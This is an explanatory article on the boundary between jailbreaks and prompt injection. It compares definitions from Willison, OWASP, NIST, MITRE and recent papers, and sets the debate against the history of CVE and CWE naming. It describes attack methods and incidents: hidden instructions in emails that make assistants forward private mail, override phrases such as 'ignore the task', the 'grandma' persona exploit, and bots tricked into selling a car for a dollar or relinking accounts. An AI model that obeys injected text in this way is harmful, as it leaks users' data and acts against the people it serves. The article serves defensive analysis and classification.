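# Jailbreaks and prompt injection: how the boundary affects reporting and legal liability

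## What is a jailbreak, what is a prompt injection, and who is involved?

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model produce output that its developer trained it to refuse or set filters to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows instead of the instructions from its application or the application's user. Both work through ordinary words placed where a model will read them, so neither requires a stolen password or a malicious program. The attacks overlap, people often use the two names interchangeably, and researchers, companies and standards bodies disagree about the boundary between them.

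A language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on large amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an attack that tries to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Many people use a model through a product that another company has built around it, such as an email assistant or a shop's help desk. Prompt injection exploits the way such a product feeds text to the model.

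### One stream of tokens

The company that built the email assistant has written a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about what the product is for, which tools the model can call (search the mailbox, send a message) and what the model must not do. When the user types a request, the application adds it after the system prompt. If the model calls the search tool, the application also adds the emails it finds. Software then turns all this text into tokens, which are fragments of text that each have a number, and the model computes a likely next token, then another, until the reply is complete.

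Simon Willison is the software developer who named prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts begun in 2022, points out that any difference between instructions and user input disappears in that single list of numbers. This can go wrong even without an attacker. In 2024 somebody built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of one of Willison's programs and asked it the meaning of life, and it answered as a witty gerbil. The release notes included a sample command asking a model to pretend to be one. The search had retrieved that passage as the closest match to the question, and the model followed it.

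Model developers use tags to mark which parts of the text a model reads are the system prompt, the user's words and tool output. They train models to give the system prompt the most authority and to treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity still reflects those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

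They then ran the probe over a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. For passages of the model's own reasoning, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's reasoning. That average was 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words, so the result depended on the style of the text and almost not at all on the tags. This matters for security because, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most.

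Models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, but training has made the newest ones much harder to inject. Willison (2026) describes a public contest in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against newer Claude models in the company's coding tool. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026, so the company trained an automated attacker to find the remaining flaws.

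However, stopping every attack in a fixed set is weaker evidence of security than it looks. In October 2025, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences using attacks that adapted to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attacks. Willison adds that the human contestants in the study defeated all 12. The study predates the newest models, but people still find vulnerabilities. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had made Claude's chat product give a user's name, home city and employer to a web page. Anthropic has since closed that route. Willison thinks the 6,000 failed emails don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

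### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to ignore the task and print something else. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, a flaw well known to web programmers. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website builds a query by inserting whatever a visitor types into the username box directly into its own code, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that makes the database delete a table, for example. The standard protection is the parameterised query, in which the site sends its code and the visitor's input separately so that the database never runs the input as code.

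Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but added a note to the post in April 2023 saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. A course made in partnership with OpenAI taught programmers a weaker substitute, which was to put untrusted text between punctuation marks. Willison got around this with text that didn't use those marks.

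The comparison with SQL injection explains the attack well but is misleading about the cure. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this case in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently by design, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such separation to enforce, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. On this view, a better comparison is with a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Builders should therefore assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model may be able to use its tools, and should limit those tools accordingly. If that is right, much of the work of prevention falls to the company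 that builds the application, whatever the company that trained the model does.

### The parties

The model developer trains the model and sets its built-in refusals. The application builder makes a product with the model, writes the system prompt, and decides what data and tools the model can access. The user is the person or organisation that uses the finished product. The fourth party is an outsider who does not use the product but writes something the model later reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening software to approve it.

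One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also builds ChatGPT. The attacker can be the user or the outsider. An injection is direct if the user types the overriding text, and indirect if the text arrives in a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that someone can exploit to break its security. An incident is an event in which harm happened or nearly happened. Disclosure means telling others about a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the responsible company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period.

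Willison recounts a case from early 2026 that involved a vulnerability, a disclosure and an incident. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI system to sort problem reports, which anyone could file in their public code repository. Adnan Khan found the vulnerability, which was that an attacker could put instructions to the system in a report's title and use them to get the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan disclosed this to the makers, who did not deal with it promptly. In the incident that followed, an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of Cline, which luckily did little more than install another program.

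### Willison's definitions

In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and defined both terms. Prompt injection is a class of attacks on applications built on language models that work by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by the application's developer. Jailbreaking is the class of attacks that try to subvert the safety filters built into the models themselves. Under these definitions, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has concatenated, or joined, trusted and untrusted text.

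One of Willison's reasons for insisting on this distinction was that the stakes differ. Willison wrote that the most common result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. The worst would be help with a real crime, but Willison knew of no case where that had happened. The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do. Making a translation tool talk like a pirate is harmless, but an injection can do harm if it reaches an assistant that can read private email and send messages.

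This ranking is outdated because more capable models can contribute more to a crime when jailbroken. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined whether the outputs gave any meaningful help towards real-world harm.

The argument about defences holds up better. A company that buys a "prompt injection" filter trained on jailbreaks may find that it catches a disguised request for a napalm recipe but lets through a request to search a mailbox for the latest sales figures and forward them to some address. The second request would be proper if it came from the mailbox's owner. It is an attack because a stranger wrote it, so a filter that looks for dangerous subjects won't catch it.

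Willison also worried that the many people who want models without safety filters would dismiss prompt injection if they thought it was about censorship. But anyone who wants a trustworthy assistant needs the problem solved.

Willison conceded that the categories overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt is jailbreaking through injection. Jailbreaking techniques can also defeat filters meant to detect injections. Other sources classify them differently. Van hamme's *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks* treats jailbreaking as a goal and injection as a method of reaching it, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, covers the two under separate headings.

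### Three cases

In case A, a user talks a plain chatbot into producing content that its developer trained it to refuse, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction. The chatbot can only write text and has no access to anyone's files. Even a plain chatbot may have a system prompt, so the concatenation test alone can't determine whether this is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Case A is a jailbreak because the refusal came from training and would still be there if the system prompt were empty.

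In case B, a shop runs a support bot on its website, with a system prompt that forbids refunds after 30 days. A customer argues, or poses as a manager, until the bot grants a late refund. The model developer has no objection to refunds, so the only rule at issue is the shop's. On Willison's test this is a direct prompt injection, though to an onlooker it would look much like case A, with someone persuading a chatbot to give in.

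Something close to Case B happened within days of the term "prompt injection" appearing. Willison reported that Twitter users were getting a recruitment company's bot to ignore its instructions, which told it to be cheerful about remote work. A more serious version came in June 2026, when attackers asked Meta's support bot to link other people's Instagram accounts to a new email address, and it did. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the attackers had simply asked a bot that had far too much power. Case B is hard to classify partly because, as in this example, it can be difficult to separate from bad design.

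In case C, a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail, it forwards private messages to the stranger. The user has done nothing unusual and may notice nothing. In January 2026 Willison described this flaw in Superhuman AI, an email product. One malicious message could make the product submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form. The company issued a fix. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

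| Case | Who wrote the text | Whose rule it broke | Who may be hurt | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot produces refused content | The user | The model developer's | Anyone the user harms with the content; the developer's reputation | The model developer, through training and filters |
| B: support bot breaks the shop's rules | The customer, as user | The application builder's (the shop's) | The shop; other customers, if the bot can reach their accounts | Mainly the shop, by limiting what the bot can grant; partly the model developer |
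| C: assistant forwards private mail | An outsider | The user's and the application builder's | The user, and the people whose messages leak | Mainly the application builder, by limiting what the assistant can send; partly the model developer |

The last column is the most open to dispute. In case C, a model developer can make injections succeed less often, but the application builder can often prevent the loss without changing the model. Willison traced the Superhuman leak to a setting that let the application load images from a Google domain, which also hosts forms that store whatever is sent to them. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an option in ChatGPT since June 2026, works on the same principle by restricting outgoing network requests, so a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI acknowledges that the mode does not stop injections from reaching the model.

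Several decisions depend on whether a case is called a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Organisations that keep public lists of vulnerabilities have to decide whether to include it. The person who finds the flaw has to decide whether to report it to a security team, which may pay for the report, or to a model behaviour team, which may follow different rules. Someone must rate the flaw's severity, and the people who maintain incident databases must decide what to count. A company's lawyers will ask whether the company must notify a regulator and whether the user broke the terms of service. Prosecutors may have to consider whether writing the prompt was a crime, and courts may have to decide whether the model developer, the application builder, the user or the attacker is liable for the harm.

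## Which definitions are in use, and which cases do they classify differently?

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, would classify cases A, B and C as prompt injection. Its ranking of risks for applications built on language models has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023, including the current one, dated August 3 (OWASP, 2026).

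Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to OWASP's list, defines prompt injection as input to a language model that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend. OWASP counts input from someone else who has the user's access as direct injection. Jailbreaking is the kind of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. SC Media's account of OWASP's earlier wording describes much the same classification.

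The test is whose intention the model departed from, and it does not require an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that the input can come from a legitimate or a malicious user.

OWASP's broad definition works best when the model developer and the application developer want the same thing. Suppose an application developer builds a tool for horror writers on another company's model, and a user talks the model past a refusal to describe a murder. This looks like a jailbreak, because the model's safety training has failed. But the definition covers only behavior the application developer did not intend, and this developer wanted the murder described, so the case falls outside it.

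OWASP keeps some related problems out of the entry. It puts system prompt extraction under a separate entry, hidden context exposure, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also lists. Once a model has tools and memory, and its actions have consequences elsewhere, OWASP moves the risk to a second list for agentic applications. Case C is close to the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises reading both.

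### NIST and MITRE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) changed its definitions between editions of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The January 2024 edition defined a direct prompt injection as text that a user enters to alter a model's behaviour, and jailbreaks as direct injections aimed at abuse.

The 2025 edition has a wider category, the direct prompting attack, for attacks that a system's main user makes through queries. It now defines a prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. Jailbreaking a model that has no system prompt is therefore a prompt injection under the 2024 definition but not under the 2025 one. The 2025 definition of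 prompt injection is close to Willison's.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS has separate entries for prompt injection, jailbreaking and extracting a system prompt. It describes a jailbreak as a state, reached through a crafted prompt injection, in which the model answers freely. Each entry is a step in an attack, so an analyst can list several for the same event. Overlap between entries therefore causes fewer problems than in a scheme that allows only one label per case.

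### Definitions in recent papers

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and a prompt injection by its method. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content the model was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text is combined with instructions from an application or a user and overrides them. The categories overlap, but neither contains the other.

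Their formal definition represents everything the model reads as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. An attacker places a text x in u (direct injection) or in a segment of d (indirect injection). The attack works if the model treats x as an authoritative instruction and produces a response that violates the policy in s or the original intent of u. The attacker tries to find the x most likely to achieve some objective O.

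In a direct injection, the attacker writes u, so the attack can violate only s, as in case B, where s belongs to the shop. In case C, the hidden instructions are in d and can violate both the application's policy and the user's intent.

It also follows that an attack with no s or u to override isn't an injection, whatever its wording. Damianakis and Psounis give the example of the "grandma" exploit, where a user asks the model to play a grandmother who recites forbidden material. If the user sends this to a model with no system prompt, it is only a jailbreak.

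Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, say that jailbreaking usually means getting a model to violate safety policies, while prompt injection means getting a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. They also say jailbreaking can be "a subclass or goal" of prompt injection. If it is a subclass, every jailbreak is a prompt injection, as OWASP classifies it, but if it is a goal, some jailbreaks can be achieved in other ways. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* avoids this ambiguity by calling them two distinct techniques, each of which can help with the other.

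A third approach classifies attacks by how the instructions reach the model. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), an audit by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counts an attack as prompt injection only if the instructions arrive through external data, such as a web page, a file or a tool description. If the user types an instruction that hijacks the model, the audit counts it as jailbreaking. This rule reverses the classification of Case B.

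Other definitions depend on who the attacker is. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker, from the attack it presents, which a third party carries out. In one version, the third party gets into a victim's ChatGPT account and edits the Custom Instructions, text that ChatGPT adds to every prompt, so that ChatGPT writes code with security flaws. In a small user study, 7 of 8 participants did not notice the flaws.

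This attack is hard to classify under any definition that assumes a text's author and route correspond, because an outsider wrote the text but it arrived through the user's own settings. Damianakis and Psounis describe a direct attacker as someone acting as the end user, and an indirect one as a third party who controls data with no authority, but the account thief is a third party with the user's authority. OWASP's phrase about someone with the user's access fits this case better and makes the attack a direct injection.

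### The hard cases

Six of these definitions give the following results when applied to some difficult cases. A few of the cells are open to argument.

| Case | OWASP | NIST, 2025 edition | MITRE ATLAS | Damianakis and Psounis | Natanzi and Tang | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Test for injection* | Did the model depart from the application developer's intention? | Did untrusted text join a more trusted party's prompt? | Did an adversary's prompt make the model act in unintended ways? | Did the attacker's text override an application's or user's instructions? | Did attacker-controlled text pass for instructions? | Did the attacker's text arrive through external data? |
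| Case B: late refund | Direct injection | Direct injection | Injection | Direct injection | Injection | Jailbreaking |
| Extraction of a system prompt | Hidden context exposure | Prompt extraction | A separate technique | Injection | Injection | Information disclosure |
| Chevrolet dealership's chatbot | Direct injection | Direct injection | Injection | Direct injection | Injection | Jailbreaking |
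| Hidden text in a document that asks for forbidden content | Indirect injection | Indirect injection | Injection, then jailbreak | Both | Both | Injection that must also defeat safety training |
| The manual that made a chatbot act as a gerbil | Indirect injection | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| August 2026 technique, used to take Grok users' data | Injection | Injection | Injection | Injection | Injection | Injection or information disclosure |
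| Same technique, used to get past Gemini's safety rules | Jailbreak, and so an injection | Jailbreak | Jailbreak by means of injection | Jailbreak; also injection if it overrode a system prompt | Jailbreak | Jailbreaking |

In the Chevrolet case, in December 2023, a visitor to the website of a dealership in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to call each reply a binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar. No model developer trains a model to refuse to discuss car prices, so the rule at issue was the dealership's, as in case B. Most of the definitions classify the two cases the same way.

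Iyer and colleagues sort attacks by how researchers write about them and, in a second scheme, by target. In the second scheme, an attack that succeeds when the model outputs harmful text counts as a bypass of safety, while one that succeeds when the model takes an action counts as hijacking. Getting a model to write malware is a bypass of safety, and getting it to run code is hijacking. This scheme also separates a shop bot that issues a refund, which is an action, from the Chevrolet bot, which only wrote a sentence. The Chevrolet case would be grouped with jailbreaks if it fit the scheme at all, although no safety training failed.

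The August 2026 technique was used both to take data from users of the chatbot Grok and to get past the safety rules of Google's Gemini. Most of the definitions give those two uses different names, so a label can apply to the use of a technique against a particular product, but not to the technique itself.

Only OWASP's definition covers Willison's gerbil chatbot, because the others require an attacker and the person who wrote the release notes wasn't one. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]* gives a similar example, which it calls "unintentional injection". A company hides instructions in a job description to detect AI-written applications, and an applicant's language model triggers them while improving a CV.

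Whether to include such accidents depends on the purpose. They distort a count of attacks, but they are useful to someone looking for flaws, because an attacker can learn from text that derails a chatbot by accident where to put text that does it on purpose. Natanzi and Tang's definition of injection excludes these accidents, but their definition of a vulnerability includes a weakness that someone triggers accidentally.

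Iyer and colleagues call a document that asks for forbidden content a compound attack, because the attacker has to get past two defences. The model must first follow instructions from a stranger's document, and then do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Demonstrated attacks of this kind usually also disguise the request or use persuasion.

The split in vocabulary seems to have left this case untested. The audit looked at six public benchmarks (standard sets of test attacks), and none of them tests whether instructions in outside data can draw harmful content from a model. HarmBench tests jailbreaks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether outside text can hijack an agent's actions or make it leak data. Iyer and colleagues placed these three benchmarks on a grid of targets and techniques, and the benchmarks had no cell in common. Attacks that combine prompt injection and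 jailbreaking go unmeasured if each benchmark's designers test for only one of the two.

### What the counts of papers measure

The same audit includes the largest count of research on the two subjects. Iyer and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract mentions of attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. They found 2,869 mentions of jailbreaking in 712 papers, about six times as many as the 472 mentions of prompt injection, which appeared in 192 papers.

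The audit sorts attacks into fine-grained types, with 316 under jailbreaking and 47 under prompt injection, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1. Much of that gap comes from the definitions. The jailbreaking types include 27 for instruction hijacking, which would count as direct prompt injection under most other definitions when there is a system prompt to override. The audit puts another 7 types, for extracting system prompts, under information disclosure. Moving both groups to prompt injection gives 289 against 81, or about 3.6 to 1.

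Jailbreaking also includes 36 types for unauthorised execution, among them attacks that exploit an agent's permission to use tools. If those were counted as prompt injection too, the ratio would be close to 2 to 1. This comparison is limited because some of these attacks would be jailbreaks under any definition, and the number of types doesn't show how often they are mentioned. But jailbreaking still has the higher count each time, so the definitions widen an imbalance that would exist anyway.

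The papers are a sample, drawn from a database kept by Promptfoo whose criteria for including papers are not public. Iyer and colleagues checked the database for 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey and found only 8. Their taxonomy still included every technique from the missing 18, because other papers in the database covered them, so its list of attack types is probably more reliable than its counts.

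The share of distinct attacks that targeted safety and alignment fell from 92% in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share aimed at hijacking systems and tools grew from 5% to 16%, as one would expect when companies connect more models to tools.

Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections that people use to build filters, and found no standard set of categories. Some datasets only label each text as an attack or not, while others use free-form descriptions. When they merged twenty of the datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions, they left out benchmarks that consist only of toxic requests, because those give the attacker no system prompt to override. Those requests would count as direct injections under OWASP's definition.

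For the 2026 edition of its top ten, OWASP sorted 6,639 real incidents into its categories, according to Respan. The incidents made up a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote by practitioners made up the rest. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had used incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

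That may be right, but the categories could also contribute. In case C, an injection causes the incident, the assistant's permission to send mail makes the injection dangerous, and the result is a leak of private messages. OWASP has an entry for each of the three. If someone classifies the incident by its result, the injection isn't counted.

### Are they one failure?

There is good evidence that jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit the same defect. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured could help either attack, since a user can imitate the style of a more trusted speaker just as well as a stranger writing an email can. One might conclude from this that the boundary isn't worth the trouble.

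*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study of 12 defences, also suggests that jailbreaks and prompt injection are related problems. The study used the same general attack methods on defences against both, and most of the defences failed. If the two problems were unrelated, one set of methods would be less likely to work so well on both.

Damianakis and Psounis found that several techniques from jailbreak research also appear in prompt injections, including giving the model a persona, telling it not to use the language of refusal, and adding strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader. Similarly, Iyer and colleagues point out that GCG, an automated method that searches for text that breaks a model's defences, can produce either a jailbreak or a prompt injection, depending on what the attacker asks for.

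Both attacks can be placed on a single ranking of authority. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the documents of several AI companies as such a ranking. The model developer's hard rules and safety training come first, followed by the system prompts of the platform and the application, then the user's message. Tool outputs and retrieved documents come last and have no authority. Lower-ranked text should not override a higher-ranked instruction. A jailbreak is an attempt to override the developer's rules and safety training, and an injection is an attempt to override instructions further down the ranking.

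The ladder makes the attacks look more alike than they are. A model that could always identify who wrote each piece of text would be safe in case C, because it would trace the hidden instructions to a stranger's email. This ability would not help in case A, where the request is already identified as coming from the user, who is entitled to make requests. The model would still have to determine whether this request is acceptable.

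Conversely, a model that never produced forbidden content would be safe in case A but would still forward the mail in case C, because forwarding mail isn't forbidden. The compound attack also supports treating the two failures as separate. If there were only one, an attacker who had got a model to obey a document would have no other defence to beat.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection share a cause but are different failures, and even if they worked in exactly the same way, they could have different victims and need different fixes. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are a precedent in web security. Both run an attacker's text as code, but cross-site scripting runs it in a visitor's browser. Respan notes that OWASP's list for web applications puts cross-site scripting under injection. But SQL injection harms the site's database, and programmers prevent it with parameterised queries. Cross-site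 scripting harms other visitors, and the main protection is to encode the page's output so that the browser displays the text without running it. The public catalogue of weaknesses gives the two separate numbers and has since added one for prompt injection, CWE-1427.

Ryu and colleagues observe that in a jailbreak the attacker and the target are often the same user, which makes the consequences for other people less direct and harder to evaluate. In case C, by contrast, the victim is someone other than the attacker, and the loss is complete as soon as the assistant sends the mail.

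Iyer and colleagues treat content filters as the fix for harmful output, and access controls and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) as the fix for harmful action. A model developer can supply filters, but it usually can't decide whether somebody else's email assistant may send messages to strangers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's main advice on prompt injection is much the same as David C's, which is to limit what the model can do once an attack succeeds. This is good advice for the builder of the assistant in case C, but it offers little in case A, where the attacker wanted the text itself and the chatbot has no other powers to take away.

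This division of labour is less clear when a user jailbreaks an agent. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text in a plain chatbot can become a command to read, write, send or execute once the model has tools. If a user persuades a coding agent to break into someone's server, the model developer's rule has failed, but the agent used tools and network access that the application builder gave it, so either company could have prevented the break-in.

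## How did cybersecurity agree on names for kinds of software flaw?

Computer security had a similar naming problem in the 1990s, though the flaws were much easier to define. Several early web servers came with a sample program called phf, which searched a phone book. It filtered dangerous characters out of whatever a visitor typed, then passed the text to the server's command interpreter. The filter missed one dangerous character, so a visitor could add a command and the server would run it.

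*A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists the names that twelve organisations used for this flaw in 1998. The security company AXENT called it "phf CGI allows remote command execution", while the US defence research agency DARPA filed it under the number 0x00000025. The names also described different things. CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, named the flaw after the faulty filter, CyberSafe after the attack, and Symantec after the result, a compromised server. A customer with products from two of these companies could not easily tell whether both checked for the same flaw.

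### A list before a taxonomy

MITRE ran into this problem as a customer, when its security staff wanted to combine the output of scanners, which test machines for known flaws, with that of intrusion detection systems, which watch for attacks. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes looking up flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One scanner had 13 tests for NFS problems, all citing the same six public advisories. A second company's database returned 20 entries, and a third company's returned 4. These figures did not show how many NFS flaws there were.

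Connecting n databases directly takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings, one for every pair. For the twelve organisations that had names for phf, that would be 66 mappings. Mapping each database to one shared list instead would take twelve. Mann and Christey accepted that translating through a list would lose some detail.

Other researchers were already working on taxonomies. Mann and Christey thought these were worthwhile but saw no consensus, because people needed different things from them. A scanner maker thinks of a flaw as a test to run, an intrusion detector maker thinks of it as a pattern in network traffic, a researcher may see a type of programming fault, and a network owner sees a risk to particular machines. Every extra field in a shared record would give these people something else to disagree about. In MITRE's own database, Mann and Christey had given up on recording precisely which operating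 systems a flaw affected.

They therefore proposed that each entry have only a unique name and a description good enough to distinguish it from the others. Their precedent was the list of the 33 known elements that Antoine Lavoisier and colleagues made in 1787. Chemists could use those names for more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a periodic table.

Even a simple list needs a rule for how finely to divide its entries. Mann and Christey wanted entries more specific than "buffer overflow", a common kind of memory error, but more general than each fault in each piece of software. Most existing tools already used roughly this level of detail.

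MITRE formed a board with 12 companies and research organisations in May 1999 and published the CVE list that September, with 321 entries. The phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067. Bill Fithen, of the emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, called CVE "a scientific necessity" in Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000).

Some vendors were less enthusiastic about CVE. Doty (1999), in *RE*, a message to a mailing list about firewalls, quotes Marcus Ranum, who thought CVE was a good start but too basic. Ranum's team would have had to add over 500 items to the list before its own alerts could use it. Ted Doty, who worked for the scanner company ISS, objected that users couldn't browse the list by category, for example to find all the high-risk flaws in file transfer programs. Aylward (1999) quotes this complaint in a reply, also titled *RE*. Doty was right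 that CVE lacked categories, but Mann and Christey had left them out on purpose.

They still had to do some classification, because MITRE had to decide when two reports should share a number. Under rules that settled in 2001 after a year and a half of revisions, two flaws in the same program get separate numbers if they are of different types. If they are of the same type, they share a number unless one affects a version that the other doesn't. An analyst therefore has to know a flaw's type and the versions it affects before deciding whether it needs its own number.

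In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE about 8,400 records of older flaws. By the time of the progress report, MITRE had eliminated 2,500 as duplicates or as outside its definition, and 3,900 needed more information. It had set aside another 1,100 for further study. Many of these were insecure configurations, which were hard to catalogue because they depend on how a particular system is set up, and people can describe the same one at several levels of detail.

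MITRE also began to let large software vendors and neutral response teams assign numbers as CVE Numbering Authorities. According to Martin and colleagues, a vendor could number only flaws in its own products. It had to follow MITRE's counting rules even where they differed from its own, and had to number a flaw even if it considered the risk too low for a public advisory.

### Sorting by cause and scoring by severity

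Companies that sell tools for checking source code needed the taxonomy that CVE had put off. These tools look for kinds of mistake in programs that may not have been released yet, so a list of known flaws in particular products is of limited use to them. In 2005 MITRE reworked the categories it used internally for CVE, as part of a NIST project on such tools. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* describes working from the bottom up to sort over 1,400 real vulnerabilities from CVE into 290 types. Martin, Barnum and Christey (2007) give a later count of 300 types in 28 broader categories. This collection became one of the three main sources for CWE, the catalogue of weaknesses. As in chemistry, the list came first and supplied the material for the taxonomy, but the process took about six years rather than 80.

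CWE classifies a flaw by the mistake that caused it, but that mistake is sometimes hard to identify. Slides by MITRE (2007) mention flaws with several causes, flaws that occur only because of an earlier one, and the difficulty of separating attacks from vulnerabilities. MITRE is still revising the catalogue's structure. Its *News & Events* (2026) reports that version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has a reworked data model.

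The CVSS scoring system rates how severe a vulnerability is. An advisory council to the US government introduced it in 2005, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. The base score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on properties of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how much they gain. Users can adjust the score for their own systems and for things that change over time, such as whether a working exploit exists, but many never do.

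### One flaw, four labels

Together these schemes separate things that the twelve names for phf had mixed up. A vulnerability is one instance of a weakness, which is the general kind of mistake. The attack pattern is the method an attacker uses, and MITRE lists these methods in another catalogue, CAPEC. The impact is what the attacker achieves. These four labels also fit case C, the email assistant.

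| Label | What it records | phf | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The kind of mistake | The program passes a visitor's text to a command interpreter without making it safe (CWE-78) | The application lets outside text act as instructions to a model (CWE-1427) |
| Attack pattern | The attacker's method | Add a command after the character that the filter misses | Hide instructions in an email that the assistant will read |
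| Vulnerability | The flaw in a particular product | The flaw in phf (CVE-1999-0067) | The flaw in that email assistant |
| Impact | What the attacker achieves | Running commands on the web server | Getting copies of private messages |

"Command injection" describes the weakness in phf and "server takeover" describes the impact, so nobody has to choose between them. Current vulnerability records also separate weakness from impact. GCVE's *CWE-358*, a page in a public database, shows a flaw that Microsoft disclosed in its PowerShell software in October 2026. The weakness is a badly implemented security check, and the impact is that an attacker can bypass a security feature over a network. A separate field records no known exploitation.

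Separate labels would help with OWASP's incident count, which may miss injections that people have classified by their results. In case C, an analyst could record the injection as the attack pattern and the leak as the impact, and list the assistant's permission to send mail as a second weakness.

They also account for part of the disagreement about jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its method, so their "jailbreak" is something like an impact and their "injection" is an attack pattern. A document with hidden text that asks for forbidden content can then be both, just as phf could be both a command injection and a server takeover. However, this doesn't help with case B, where people disagree about which attack pattern a customer's pleading belongs to.

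### Two names that lasted

SQL injection is the model of a successful name. It identifies the language involved and what the attacker does. The cause is the line of code that builds the query, and whoever maintains that line has to fix it by using parameterised queries.

Even so, SQL injection took a long time to bring under control. David C dates the first descriptions to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010, and says a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Programmers could have used parameterised queries for most of that time, but many didn't, even though there was agreement on the flaw's name, cause and cure.

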